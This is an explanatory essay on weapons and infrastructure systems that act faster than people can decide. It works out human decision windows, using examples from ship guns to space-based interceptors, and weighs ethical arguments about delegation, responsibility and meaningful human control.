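# Designing trustworthy and ethical defence and control systems that act faster than people can decide

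## Which systems act faster than people, and where human decisions enter

A machine-speed system is an automatic system that must choose and act in less time than a person needs to judge the case. Some are weapons, such as the guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. Others protect infrastructure, such as relays that cut off faulty power lines, systems that shut down reactors, and security software that disconnects hacked computers from their network. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT invented during the Second World War. At least 89 countries had automatic air defences by the time of the survey. The people who build, command and regulate machine-speed systems are responsible for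 actions that nobody chose at the moment they happened.

### From detection to firing

In October 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles. Navies had prepared for attacks by piloted aircraft, which posed a different problem from small, fast, low-flying missiles. One American response was the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980.

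A person starts the Phalanx sequence by turning the mount on and putting it in automatic mode with the magazine loaded. According to the naval reference site NavWeaps, a search radar then picks up an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles, and software begins to track it. A second radar locks on at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two. The radar follows both the missile and the outgoing bullets, and the mount corrects its aim until the two meet. Firing stops when the target vanishes from the radar or lurches in a way that suggests its airframe has broken up, and the gun turns to the next threat. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), an official fact sheet, calls Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon that does all of this by itself, but the Dutch Goalkeeper gun runs much the same sequence.

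Before firing, the Phalanx software checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could hit the ship given its heading and speed, and whether its speed falls between a set minimum and maximum. The operator can adjust those speed limits by hand. None of these checks identifies the object. Phalanx also does not read the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, so the software treats a friendly aircraft that flies like a missile as a missile.

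A missile at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, would cover the ten miles in about a minute and the last two in about twelve seconds. In January 2024, a missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, about six seconds from impact at the same assumed speed, before the ship's Phalanx shot it down (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). Such attacks are no longer rare. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four missiles on one deployment (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*).

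The Phalanx gun has failed both by not firing at a real threat and by firing at a false one. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was in standby. In February 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff (radar-reflecting decoy material), and four rounds struck the battleship USS Missouri. NavWeaps describes this as a malfunction during an Iraqi missile attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon and traces it to a human false alarm. In that account, another ship saw smoke from a dynamited oil well and warned of a missile, so Missouri launched the chaff that the Phalanx then fired at.

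Putting a person in control of firing does not rule out mistakes. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. A review board concluded that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered fire too early.

### Other families, other deadlines

Armoured vehicles carry a smaller system similar to the ship's gun, called an active protection system, which detects an incoming anti-tank rocket or missile and fires pellets or a small rocket at it. According to a US congressional report that SIPRI cites, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. All 17 models in SIPRI's dataset complete the whole sequence, from detection to interception, without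 human approval.

Air and missile defence batteries cover wider areas and usually have more time, though not always much. Britain's Rapier took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Numbers press on the crew as well as speed. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, and no crew could weigh those cases one by one even if each allowed a minute. (An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target.)

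On the civilian side, a protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. A reactor trip system monitors quantities such as power, temperature and coolant pressure, and shuts down the chain reaction when one crosses a limit. Automated cyber response blocks malicious code, suspends an account or isolates a machine. The deadline for each action depends on the particular line, reactor or network.

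| Family | Typical time to act | What sets it | What a wrong action costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | About a minute from detection to impact, 12 seconds from firing range (arithmetic from NavWeaps' distances, at 300 metres a second) | The missile's speed and how far off the radar detects it | Friendly fire, as when Jarrett hit Missouri |
| Vehicle active protection | Under 1 millisecond for one German system (SIPRI) | How close the attacker is | Injury to soldiers or civilians near the vehicle |
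| Air and missile defence | 6 seconds from detection to launch for Rapier (SIPRI) | Speed, range and number of attackers | Loss of an airliner or a friendly aircraft |
| Protective relay | Before the fault damages equipment or unsettles the grid | Size and place of the fault | A healthy line goes dead and its load moves to other lines |
| Reactor trip system | Before the fuel or the cooling system passes a safe limit | How fast the reactor's condition can worsen | Lost electricity and an abrupt shutdown of the plant |
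| Automated cyber response | Before the intruder or the malicious code spreads | Speed of spread through the network | A legitimate user or a vital service loses its connection |

The consequences in the last column differ in kind. When something fails or the readings are unclear, a reactor can fall back to a safe state in which the chain reaction is stopped and the core is still cooled. Its designers can therefore accept many false alarms to keep misses very rare. A warship under attack has no comparable state, since holding fire may mean taking the hit. A power line is an intermediate case, because opening the breaker protects the equipment but may also cut power to a hospital. Advice from infrastructure therefore applies to weapons only if it still holds when there is no safe state.

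### Sense, decide, act

All these systems repeat the same cycle, whose steps SIPRI calls sense, decide and act. Sensors gather data and software interprets it, a control program selects a response, and a gun, a breaker or a piece of code carries out that response.

These systems differ mainly in how they decide. The simplest programs follow if-then rules. SIPRI's example is a landmine that detonates if the weight on it lies between two set values. A basic overcurrent relay works in the same way but responds to current instead of weight. More complex programs keep a model of the world so that they can account for things their sensors do not directly show. Others compare possible actions by how well each would serve a goal, as the software in a long-range air-to-air missile does when it looks for the quickest and most efficient route to its target. This makes them more flexible, but their behaviour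 can still be explained because they do what their code prescribes. Randomised algorithms, by contrast, can produce different behaviour from identical inputs, so engineers rarely use them where a failure could kill someone.

A person can be in one of three positions relative to this cycle. *In the loop* means a person must approve each action. *On the loop* means a person watches and can stop it. *Out of the loop* means no person can intervene in time. SIPRI found that air defence batteries offer both in-the-loop and on-the-loop modes, and that commanders choose between them according to the threat. The best-known example is the settings of the Aegis and Patriot systems. A tank's crew can switch off its active protection, but nobody can veto an individual interception because it is over in milliseconds.

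These labels describe a procedure, but they can mislead when time is short. A sailor with a button that stops the gun is on the loop if the missile appears at ten miles, but out of it if the missile first appears at one mile, because there is too little time to decide. The label therefore depends on the decision window, which is the time left for a decision after subtracting the time needed to detect the event and carry out the response. Better displays help only if that window is long enough to use them. RTX's *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer's page on Phalanx, advertises control stations on the current version that let operators identify a target by eye before engagement. That is valuable against a slow boat or a helicopter but of little use against a missile six seconds away.

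### Written rules and learned models

Engineers can write a machine's rules themselves, as they did with the three Phalanx tests, or train a model to extract statistical patterns from many examples. Most long-serving machine-speed systems use written rules. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants new law on such weapons, similarly describes older systems as mostly defensive, often fixed in one place beside their operators, and using fixed "target profiles".

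A written rule is useful because people can read it. Without firing the gun, an inspector can find out what Phalanx will do with an inbound object above the maximum speed. But the rule covers only the situations its writers anticipated, which can leave out things like chaff clouds and aircraft towing targets.

Learned models do better at tasks nobody can write rules for, especially recognising objects in images. They also fail in ways people find hard to anticipate. SIPRI cites one experiment in which an invisible change to an image made a classifier label a lion as a library, and another in which classifiers reported more than 99 per cent confidence in their labels for pictures that no human could recognise as anything. It is difficult to tell what such a model has learned, and so how it will treat inputs unlike its training data. If a model keeps learning after deployment, the version in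 use is no longer the one that passed the tests.

The good record of older systems is weak evidence about new machine-learning weapons, because it comes from machines with narrow jobs and rules people can read, usually with a crew a few metres away. In 2017 SIPRI wrote that machine learning in weapons had not left the laboratory, and it thought deployment unlikely in the near future. But *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), a paper critical of the trend, reports that many of the new weapons were seeing their first real use in Ukraine.

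### Deciding before the event

When a system acts too fast for people to decide in the moment, they decide earlier, when they design, configure, approve and switch on the system. These decisions come days or decades before the system acts, and governing machine-speed systems depends on them.

Some human decisions are made during design and are partly ethical, even though they look technical. The US Army uses a land version of Phalanx, called C-RAM, to protect bases from rockets and mortars. Bullets that miss at sea fall in the water, but over a city such as Baghdad they could fall on people, so C-RAM fires ammunition that destroys itself in flight. C-RAM also engages only objects in the air, whereas the naval gun can fire at boats. SIPRI attributes this difference to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. Israel's Iron Dome estimates where an incoming rocket will land and may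 recommend letting it fall if nothing important is there, which requires people to decide beforehand what counts as important.

Crews configure air defence systems closer to the event. During operations, they load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark zones where it is safe to fire. Approval depends on tests. The US Navy fired several kinds of missile at a decommissioned destroyer fitted with a prototype Phalanx, which shot all of them down, and after the Falklands War it spent another year testing the gun against live warheads. Finally, the commander decides whether to select automatic mode, which the commander of USS Stark did not do.

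Critics of autonomous weapons raise a serious objection to this picture, that deciding in advance differs from deciding about a particular case. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that once a person has deployed such a weapon, it can apply force for a period without anyone's direct approval. Whoever set the speed limits has authorised an attack on anything that meets them during that period, including things that person never imagined. How much this matters depends on how long the period lasts and what may appear during it. PAX accepts that guns which defend against incoming projectiles have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. It would be hard to say the same of a weapon that spends hours over a town looking for vehicles.

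### Trust and trustworthiness

Early decisions rest on a belief about how the system will behave, and that belief can be wrong. Trust is the confidence people have in the system, shown by whether they switch it on and accept its output, while trustworthiness is how much confidence the system merits. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) quotes the aim of a British research programme as systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". The distinction is useful because a system can have either quality without the other. For instance, a maker's good reputation can increase trust without improving the software.

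Operators can trust an automated system less or more than its reliability warrants. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the accounts SIPRI relies on, the ship's combat system had correctly shown an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, trusted the system too little and took the aircraft for a fighter descending to attack. The friendly-fire accidents with Patriot missile batteries in 2003 are the usual example of too much trust.

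The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. Krause treats this as partly a design problem, because a system with limited abilities and wide freedom to act invites over-trust, while a capable system with little freedom is underused. Calibration is harder at machine speed. A person working with a slow system can rely on it a little less after each odd result, but a warship's captain expresses trust mostly through one setting, chosen before the missile appears. Standby risks a missile strike, as happened to the Stark, and automatic risks hitting a friendly ship a few miles away.

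## Working out how much time a person has to decide

Whether a captain should choose standby or automatic depends partly on how many seconds the crew would have if the gun waited for them. A subtraction gives the answer:

Decision window = warning time − time to detect and track − time to respond

Warning time runs from the moment a sensor could first pick up the threat to the moment of damage. Detection and tracking time is how long software takes to separate a real object from noise and work out where it is heading. Response time covers everything that has to happen after the decision, such as turning a launcher, flying an interceptor out to the missile or opening a breaker. If subtracting detection, tracking and response time from warning time gives a negative number, neither a person nor a machine can act in time.

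### A missile over the horizon

When a missile skims the sea, the curve of the Earth limits the warning time. A radar's horizon in kilometres is about 4.12(√h1 + √h2), where h1 is the height of the radar in metres and h2 the height of the missile. The factor of 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. A radar 20 metres above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 km away. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 31 seconds at 900 metres a second.

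Suppose that tracking and response together take 25 seconds, a figure chosen for illustration and not taken from any real ship. The crew then has 67 seconds to decide about the slow missile and about 6 seconds for the fast one. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to less than a tenth of what it was, because tracking and response still take 25 seconds.

Small improvements make a large difference for the same reason. Cutting the tracking time by five seconds would nearly double the window against the fast missile. Raising the radar to 40 metres would extend the horizon to 35 km and the window to 14 seconds. Losses have just as large an effect. If the radar detected the fast missile only at 10 nautical miles, the missile would arrive in 21 seconds, leaving no window.

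A person also has less time to judge each missile when several arrive together. If one person judges eight missiles in turn, they have about 8 seconds for each at the slow speed and under 1 second at the fast speed. Several officers could share the work, or the commander could make a single decision about the whole raid and keep the full 67 seconds. But a commander who makes a single decision is unlikely to notice if one of the eight tracks is a friendly aircraft.

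Some machine-speed systems have far less time than these figures. A rocket launched 100 metres from a vehicle at 250 metres a second reaches it in 0.4 seconds, and that is the total before any deductions. A protective relay that acts within three cycles of a 50-hertz current takes at most 60 milliseconds.

### How long people take

People respond fastest in a simple reaction, where they have nothing to decide. Woods and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 people press a button whenever a target appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for equipment delays. Even 213 milliseconds is more than three times as long as the relay takes.

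Recognising something takes about twice as long. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds at 15 volunteers, who had to release a button only if the picture contained an animal. They were right 94 per cent of the time, and their median response time was 445 milliseconds. A vehicle's crew that responded as quickly would recognise the rocket just after it hit. The test conditions were also favourable, because the volunteers were waiting for the picture, had one question to answer and already had a finger on the button.

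People who are not already in control take longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car and prompted them to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. Some therefore took longer than the six-second window against the fast missile, and judging whether a radar track is hostile is arguably harder than taking back control of a car.

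Considered judgement can take minutes, and hurrying it reduces accuracy. In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?*, ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) gave 42 hospital doctors in specialist training eight written cases to diagnose, and put some of the doctors under time pressure. The hurried doctors spent an average of 96 seconds on a case and scored 0.33 out of 1 for accuracy, while the others spent 152 seconds and scored 0.51. That works out at 37 per cent more errors under pressure. Written medical cases are very different from radar tracks, and a crew that has drilled for a handful of situations should be quicker than a doctor facing an unfamiliar patient. The size of the drop may therefore not carry over to a warship, though it would be surprising if haste did not reduce a crew's accuracy at all.

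More time does not guarantee a better decision either. The crew of the Vincennes fired at Flight 655 about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

### Approve, veto or neither

A person can approve each action if the time available is comfortably longer than they need to make a considered judgement. If they only have time to notice that something is wrong and press a button, they can veto an action but not approve it. With less than about a second, nobody can intervene. The boundary between approving and vetoing is rough, and depends on how hard the case is and how often the crew has rehearsed it.

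| Case | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 67 seconds | Approve, if the crew has rehearsed the case |
| One missile at 900 m/s | About 6 seconds | Veto at best |
| Eight missiles at 300 m/s | About 8 seconds each | Veto single shots, or approve the response to the whole raid |
| Eight missiles at 900 m/s | Under 1 second each | Nothing about single shots |
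| Rocket from 100 m at 250 m/s | Under 0.4 seconds | Nothing |
| Relay acting in three cycles | Under 60 milliseconds | Nothing |

Approval and veto also differ in what happens when the person freezes. A system that needs approval does not fire and may miss a real threat, while one that the person can only veto fires even if the alarm is false. A designer who switches from approval to veto to save a few seconds therefore also changes which mistake the system makes by default.

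### The case for removing the human step

Some people argue that the human step must be removed because rivals will remove it. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, argues that software can cut the time for observing and interpreting to almost nothing, but the decision cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An adversary that leaves the decision to a machine will be faster by orders of magnitude, so a review step can be a handicap as well as a safeguard.

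The piece starts with cyber defence, where mistakes risk fewer lives. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and the first attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

So far these figures support faster patching more than they support removing the reviewer. An engineer's 20-minute check of a proposed patch takes between one and two per cent of a day. In an organisation that takes weeks to install patches, most of the delay probably comes from queues and maintenance schedules, so removing the check would hardly shorten it. If the average fell to a minute, the case for removing the reviewer would be much stronger. Even then, the piece does not recommend autonomy everywhere,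 and it treats lethal decisions as the harder case.

A government may delegate a decision to a machine for reasons other than speed. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) recounts a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He imagines that the American ships blockading Cuba carry autonomous weapons that fire on any Soviet ship that breaks the blockade. A cargo ship approaches slowly enough for a captain to think and to call Washington. The weapons are there to make the threat more credible, though Horowitz doubts that Moscow would have believed in them. A government that delegates for this reason should say so rather than claim that people have too little time to decide.

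### Buying time

Designers and commanders control a good deal of the warning time, which the claim that speed leaves no choice treats as fixed. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 km against the same sea-skimming missile. On the same 25-second assumption, that widens the window against the fast missile from 6 seconds to nearly 4 minutes. Distance also adds time if a sensor detects the launch, since a missile travelling at 300 metres a second takes 11 minutes to cover 200 km.

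Armour, dispersal and redundancy instead reduce the damage a miss can do. If a vehicle can survive a hit, its crew can accept a protection system that holds its fire when people are nearby. A fleet that has spread out does not lose everything to one salvo. A power grid with spare lines can lose one and give its operators time to rearrange the rest, although a relay still has to clear the original fault. All of these measures have drawbacks. The radar aircraft has to stay in the air around the clock, armour is heavy, and a destroyer that keeps its distance may be unable to protect the shipping it is escorting.

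A president warned of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide how to respond. In *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, Wright and Fetter (2026) studied weapons that put a warhead into a partial orbit and then brake it so that it falls on its target. In their timeline for an ordinary intercontinental missile, which takes 30 to 35 minutes to arrive, American satellites detect the launch within about a minute, the president hears of it between minutes 4 and 9, and radars confirm it at minute 10. That can leave as little as 20 minutes between the alert and the explosion. A warhead in a low orbit could cut this to about 10 minutes. Radars would not confirm the attack until minute 15, and the target could be reliably predicted only about two minutes before impact.

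Even so, Wright and Fetter do not recommend handing the decision to a machine. Submarines at sea, many missile silos and any dispersed bombers would survive such an attack. In a crisis, the United States could also plan its responses beforehand and move the president or successors to aircraft that would survive. An attacker could then not count on preventing retaliation, and there would be less pressure to decide within ten minutes. If the attacker could pass the weapon off as a satellite until it began to descend, the warning would shrink to a few minutes. This preparation would matter most then, because there would be too little time to move anyone.

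Planners can also gain time by accepting weaker evidence. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes an American doctrine for regional missile warning that risks false warnings in order to alert people sooner. That is reasonable when people respond to the warning by taking shelter. The United States requires stronger evidence before launching its silo-based missiles on warning. According to Wright and Fetter, both satellites and radars must detect the attack, which delays the decision by minutes but guards against a fault in one type of sensor.

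### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and many can manoeuvre in flight. Chierici (2025) writes in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity* that they leave people virtually no time to verify a threat or weigh the harm to bystanders. Whether that is true depends on how high the weapon flies and where the sensors are.

Suppose a glide vehicle at an altitude of 30 km approaches the ship from the earlier example at 1,500 metres a second. The radar's horizon for a target at that height is more than 700 km away. Even if the radar detects the vehicle only at 300 km, the warning time is 200 seconds, more than twice that for the much slower sea-skimmer. At double the speed, the warning time is 100 seconds, still slightly longer than for the sea-skimmer. With a missile that could fly at 1,500 metres a second just above the waves, the warning time would be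 18 seconds, leaving no window for a person to decide.

These figures somewhat overstate the time the defender has. A glide vehicle can turn, so the crew may not know until late whether their ship is the target, and an interceptor needs more than a few seconds to reach a distant vehicle. Still, height matters a great deal. Wright and Fetter estimate that ground radars would detect a warhead travelling at an altitude of 120 km, far below the path of an ordinary long-range missile, from perhaps 1,000 km away instead of 4,000 to 5,000 km.

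Chierici would still have a person confirm the identity of a target except in "extreme point-defence scenarios", meaning the last-ditch protection of a single place. He also points out that an object travelling at five times the speed of sound looks very different from an airliner in the sensor data. The crew may therefore have less time than usual but find the object easier to identify. Whoever sets the rules for firing must still allow for the risk of debris falling on people.

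### Hitting a missile while its engine burns

The hardest case is boost-phase interception, hitting a long-range missile while its engine is still burning. At that stage the missile is a bright target and has not yet released its decoys. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence programme, now called Golden Dome, that is meant to include interceptors in orbit for this purpose.

A month later, the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) worked through the timing for two North Korean missiles. The Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for 289 seconds, while the Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel for about 170. Sensors would detect the solid-fuel missile about 30 seconds after launch, and calculating where to send an interceptor would take another 15, so the earliest possible shot comes at 45 seconds. The latest useful hit comes at about 165 seconds. That leaves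 120 seconds for both the decision to fire and the interceptor's flight.

The study then calculated how many interceptors would have to be in orbit for at least one to be within reach of each missile, first with almost automatic firing and then with 30 seconds to decide.

| Attack | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
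| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The difference between the two missiles arises mostly because an interceptor with less time to fly covers a smaller circle, and the area of a circle shrinks with the square of its radius. Thirty seconds is a small part of the interceptor's flight time against the slow-burning missile but a quarter of it against the fast-burning one.

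So in orbit, giving a person time to decide requires more interceptors, another 20,000 in the worst of these cases. The study also covered interceptors on ships or drones off the North Korean coast, where no amount of money would provide that time. They could protect the American West Coast from a Hwasong-18 only by firing from a very small area at best, and allowing 30 seconds to decide eliminated that area. They could not protect the north-east from any area, even with automatic firing, so removing the person from the decision would not have helped.

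The 30 seconds cover checking as well as human reflection. The American Physical Society uses "decision time" for any extra time spent checking whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other rocket or a trick. Lamb (2026), the physicist who chaired the society's study, says in the conference abstract *The "Golden Dome"* that a defence would usually need at least 30 seconds for this. Firing sooner raises the risk of shooting by mistake, whether a person or a program gives the order.

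Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, reach a similar result with a different model. They tested release times, the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's, of 15, 30 and 45 seconds. Against a small group of imaginary North Korean missiles that burn for 100 seconds, each step up roughly doubled the number of interceptors needed. With 30 seconds and a fairly realistic interceptor, the defence needed more than 5,000. The 15-second version is cheaper but leaves "functionally no decision time", and it might shoot at a peaceful space launch. It would also be easier to fool. China, for instance, could use up the system's interceptors by regularly launching cheap research rockets that look like missiles to the sensors.

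Attackers can shorten the time further by using faster-burning boosters. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) cites Defense Department studies of boosters that burn out in less than a minute. If detection took as long as the American Physical Society assumes, such a missile would finish burning no more than 15 seconds after the system could first fire automatically. An interceptor at 4 km a second could travel at most 60 km in that time, so even full automation would not make the defence work against such missiles.

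Launching interceptors early may give a person some more time to decide. Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, simulated interceptors that launch as soon as the system identifies a threat and correct their course as better data arrive. They propose this to reduce the number of interceptors needed. In principle, it could also let a person decide just before impact instead of before launch, with the interceptor turning away if nobody approved. A false alarm would then waste an interceptor but not destroy anyone's satellite launcher. However, the method depends on reliable early detection, which they leave for later work.

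Waiting until the missile's engine has burned out gives a person far more time to decide, since the next phase of flight lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The US Space Force's Space Systems Command now describes interceptors that would work in that phase as well. Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026), by two MIT researchers, objects that this replaces one prohibitive problem with another, because the missile could have released its decoys by then. A person would have minutes to think but might be unable to tell which object was the warhead.

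Cost constrains either version. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a defence like the one in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the orbiting interceptors the most expensive part. Aviation Week reported that General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the Pentagon would not produce boost-phase interceptors in space unless they were affordable and scalable, "because we have other options". Since he treats these interceptors as optional, it is hard to argue that boost-phase defence forces anyone to delegate the decision to fire.

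## Deciding which decisions may be left to a machine

When the decision window is short, nobody can approve each action in time. People must still decide whether a machine may act without approval, because they could instead decline to build the system or keep ships out of range. The moral arguments about that choice mostly concern weapons that select people to kill. They apply less well to guns that shoot at missiles, and some don't apply to relays at all.

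### Who answers for the machine

People ordinarily hold a machine's operator responsible when it works as specified, and its manufacturer when it does not. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that this practice is based on control, which the operator has because they can learn from the manual what the machine will do. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so the manual is no longer a reliable guide to its behaviour. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control to be blamed fairly.

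Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned of the machine's limits, and they could not control what it learned. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer. But a machine that suffered as people do would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would only put one person at risk instead of another. Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He argues that an army treats its enemies "like vermin" if it ignores this requirement.

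Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but cannot bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. When children in the Lord's Resistance Army kill, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm them are clearly responsible. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligent, and that person's partial independence does not excuse the negligence.

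This answer is convincing when a commander had reason to expect trouble, but less so when a machine has passed every reasonable test and then does something unexpected. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in such a case, and point out that the same is true in ordinary engineering. If a properly built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, its builders did all that morality required. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem.

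Neither version of the gap covers a gun like Phalanx, whose rules stay fixed in use. Sparrow himself puts existing autonomous weapons in the same class as artillery, where whoever fires accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a more ordinary gap that could affect such a gun, in which no single person both understands the machine and expects to answer for it. The programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do.

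### Dignity and judgements about people

According to the dignity argument, killing a person is wrong in itself when no human being has considered that person and judged that there is reason to kill them. Better software would not change this, nor would having someone to take the blame. The Holy See has taken this position. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a person must initiate each attack close to the time it happens, and must have "sufficient time to be deliberative" (quoted in Devitt, 2023, *Meaningful Human Command*). *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, starts from the revulsion that almost everyone feels at machines deciding to kill. That revulsion may build support for a treaty, but it does not explain why the killing is wrong.

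One reply to the dignity argument is that war already kills people whom nobody has considered. Artillery crews often never see the people their shells hit, and a frightened soldier may shoot at a shape. A villager might prefer the machine if it made death less likely. Defenders of the argument can answer that the artillery crew at least chose to fire at that place at that time, whereas a weapon that searches for people leaves even the place and time open. The objection is therefore strongest against weapons that search for people, and it applies to a gun that fires at missiles only when the gun endangers people by mistake.

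Another argument against delegation is that machines may lack the competence to make these decisions. The ethics and law of war require distinction, which means attacking combatants and not civilians, and proportionality, which means the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) retells a case from an American colonel who served in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw. The two principles offer little guidance on which to choose, and it is hard to see how anyone could write the answer into software.

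People can avoid some of this difficulty by making the judgement earlier, when they choose where and when a weapon may operate. For example, they can restrict it to the open sea, where there are no apartment buildings. But proportionality depends on who is present at the time of the attack, so an earlier judgement becomes less reliable as people move around.

### Protecting people and making fewer mistakes

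The first reason to delegate a decision to a machine is to protect people under attack. If a machine can save a crew when a person cannot, refusing to use it also needs a justification. A captain who leaves a gun in standby, as the Stark's commander did, has made a decision too, and Devitt holds commanders responsible for what they fail to do as well as for what they do.

This duty does not allow a captain to protect the crew by moving the danger onto bystanders. Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons, but they reject the view that an army may increase the risk to civilians to reduce the risk to its own soldiers.

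The other argument in favour is that machines may make fewer mistakes than frightened people such as the Vincennes crew. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has proposed an "ethical governor" to keep a weapon's actions within the laws of war, argues that it is acceptable for robots to fight if fewer people would die than if soldiers were sent. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, also expects robots to reduce suffering overall.

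But a policy that reduces total deaths can still wrong particular people. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and about 20 die. Another cuts the deaths to about 11, but does so by raising the risk for one million of those people fivefold, to 1 in 100,000. Those million people have a strong complaint even though fewer people die.

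Simpson and Müller therefore propose a test based on the risk to civilians on the other side. That risk must be lower than it would be from an all-human force, and as low as the technology allows. The comparison has to cover the whole campaign, because a weapon that halves the risk in each attack but makes attacks three times as frequent raises the total risk by half. Arkin expects that autonomous weapons would pass this test, while the roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that they would not.

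### Tracking and tracing

Much of the political debate has settled on the phrase "meaningful human control", a contested requirement that a system's actions follow human reasons and that people can trace those actions to someone responsible. Many governments accepted the principle before anyone had a detailed account of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one by adapting a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

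Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. This includes how the system would have responded if the facts had been different. Even when there are no children at a target, the system meets the condition only if it would have noticed any who were there and the attack would then have stopped. An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies shows how a system can fail this test while giving correct answers. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so the classifier learned to recognise snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

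The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. For example, drunk drivers may be unable to steer properly when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

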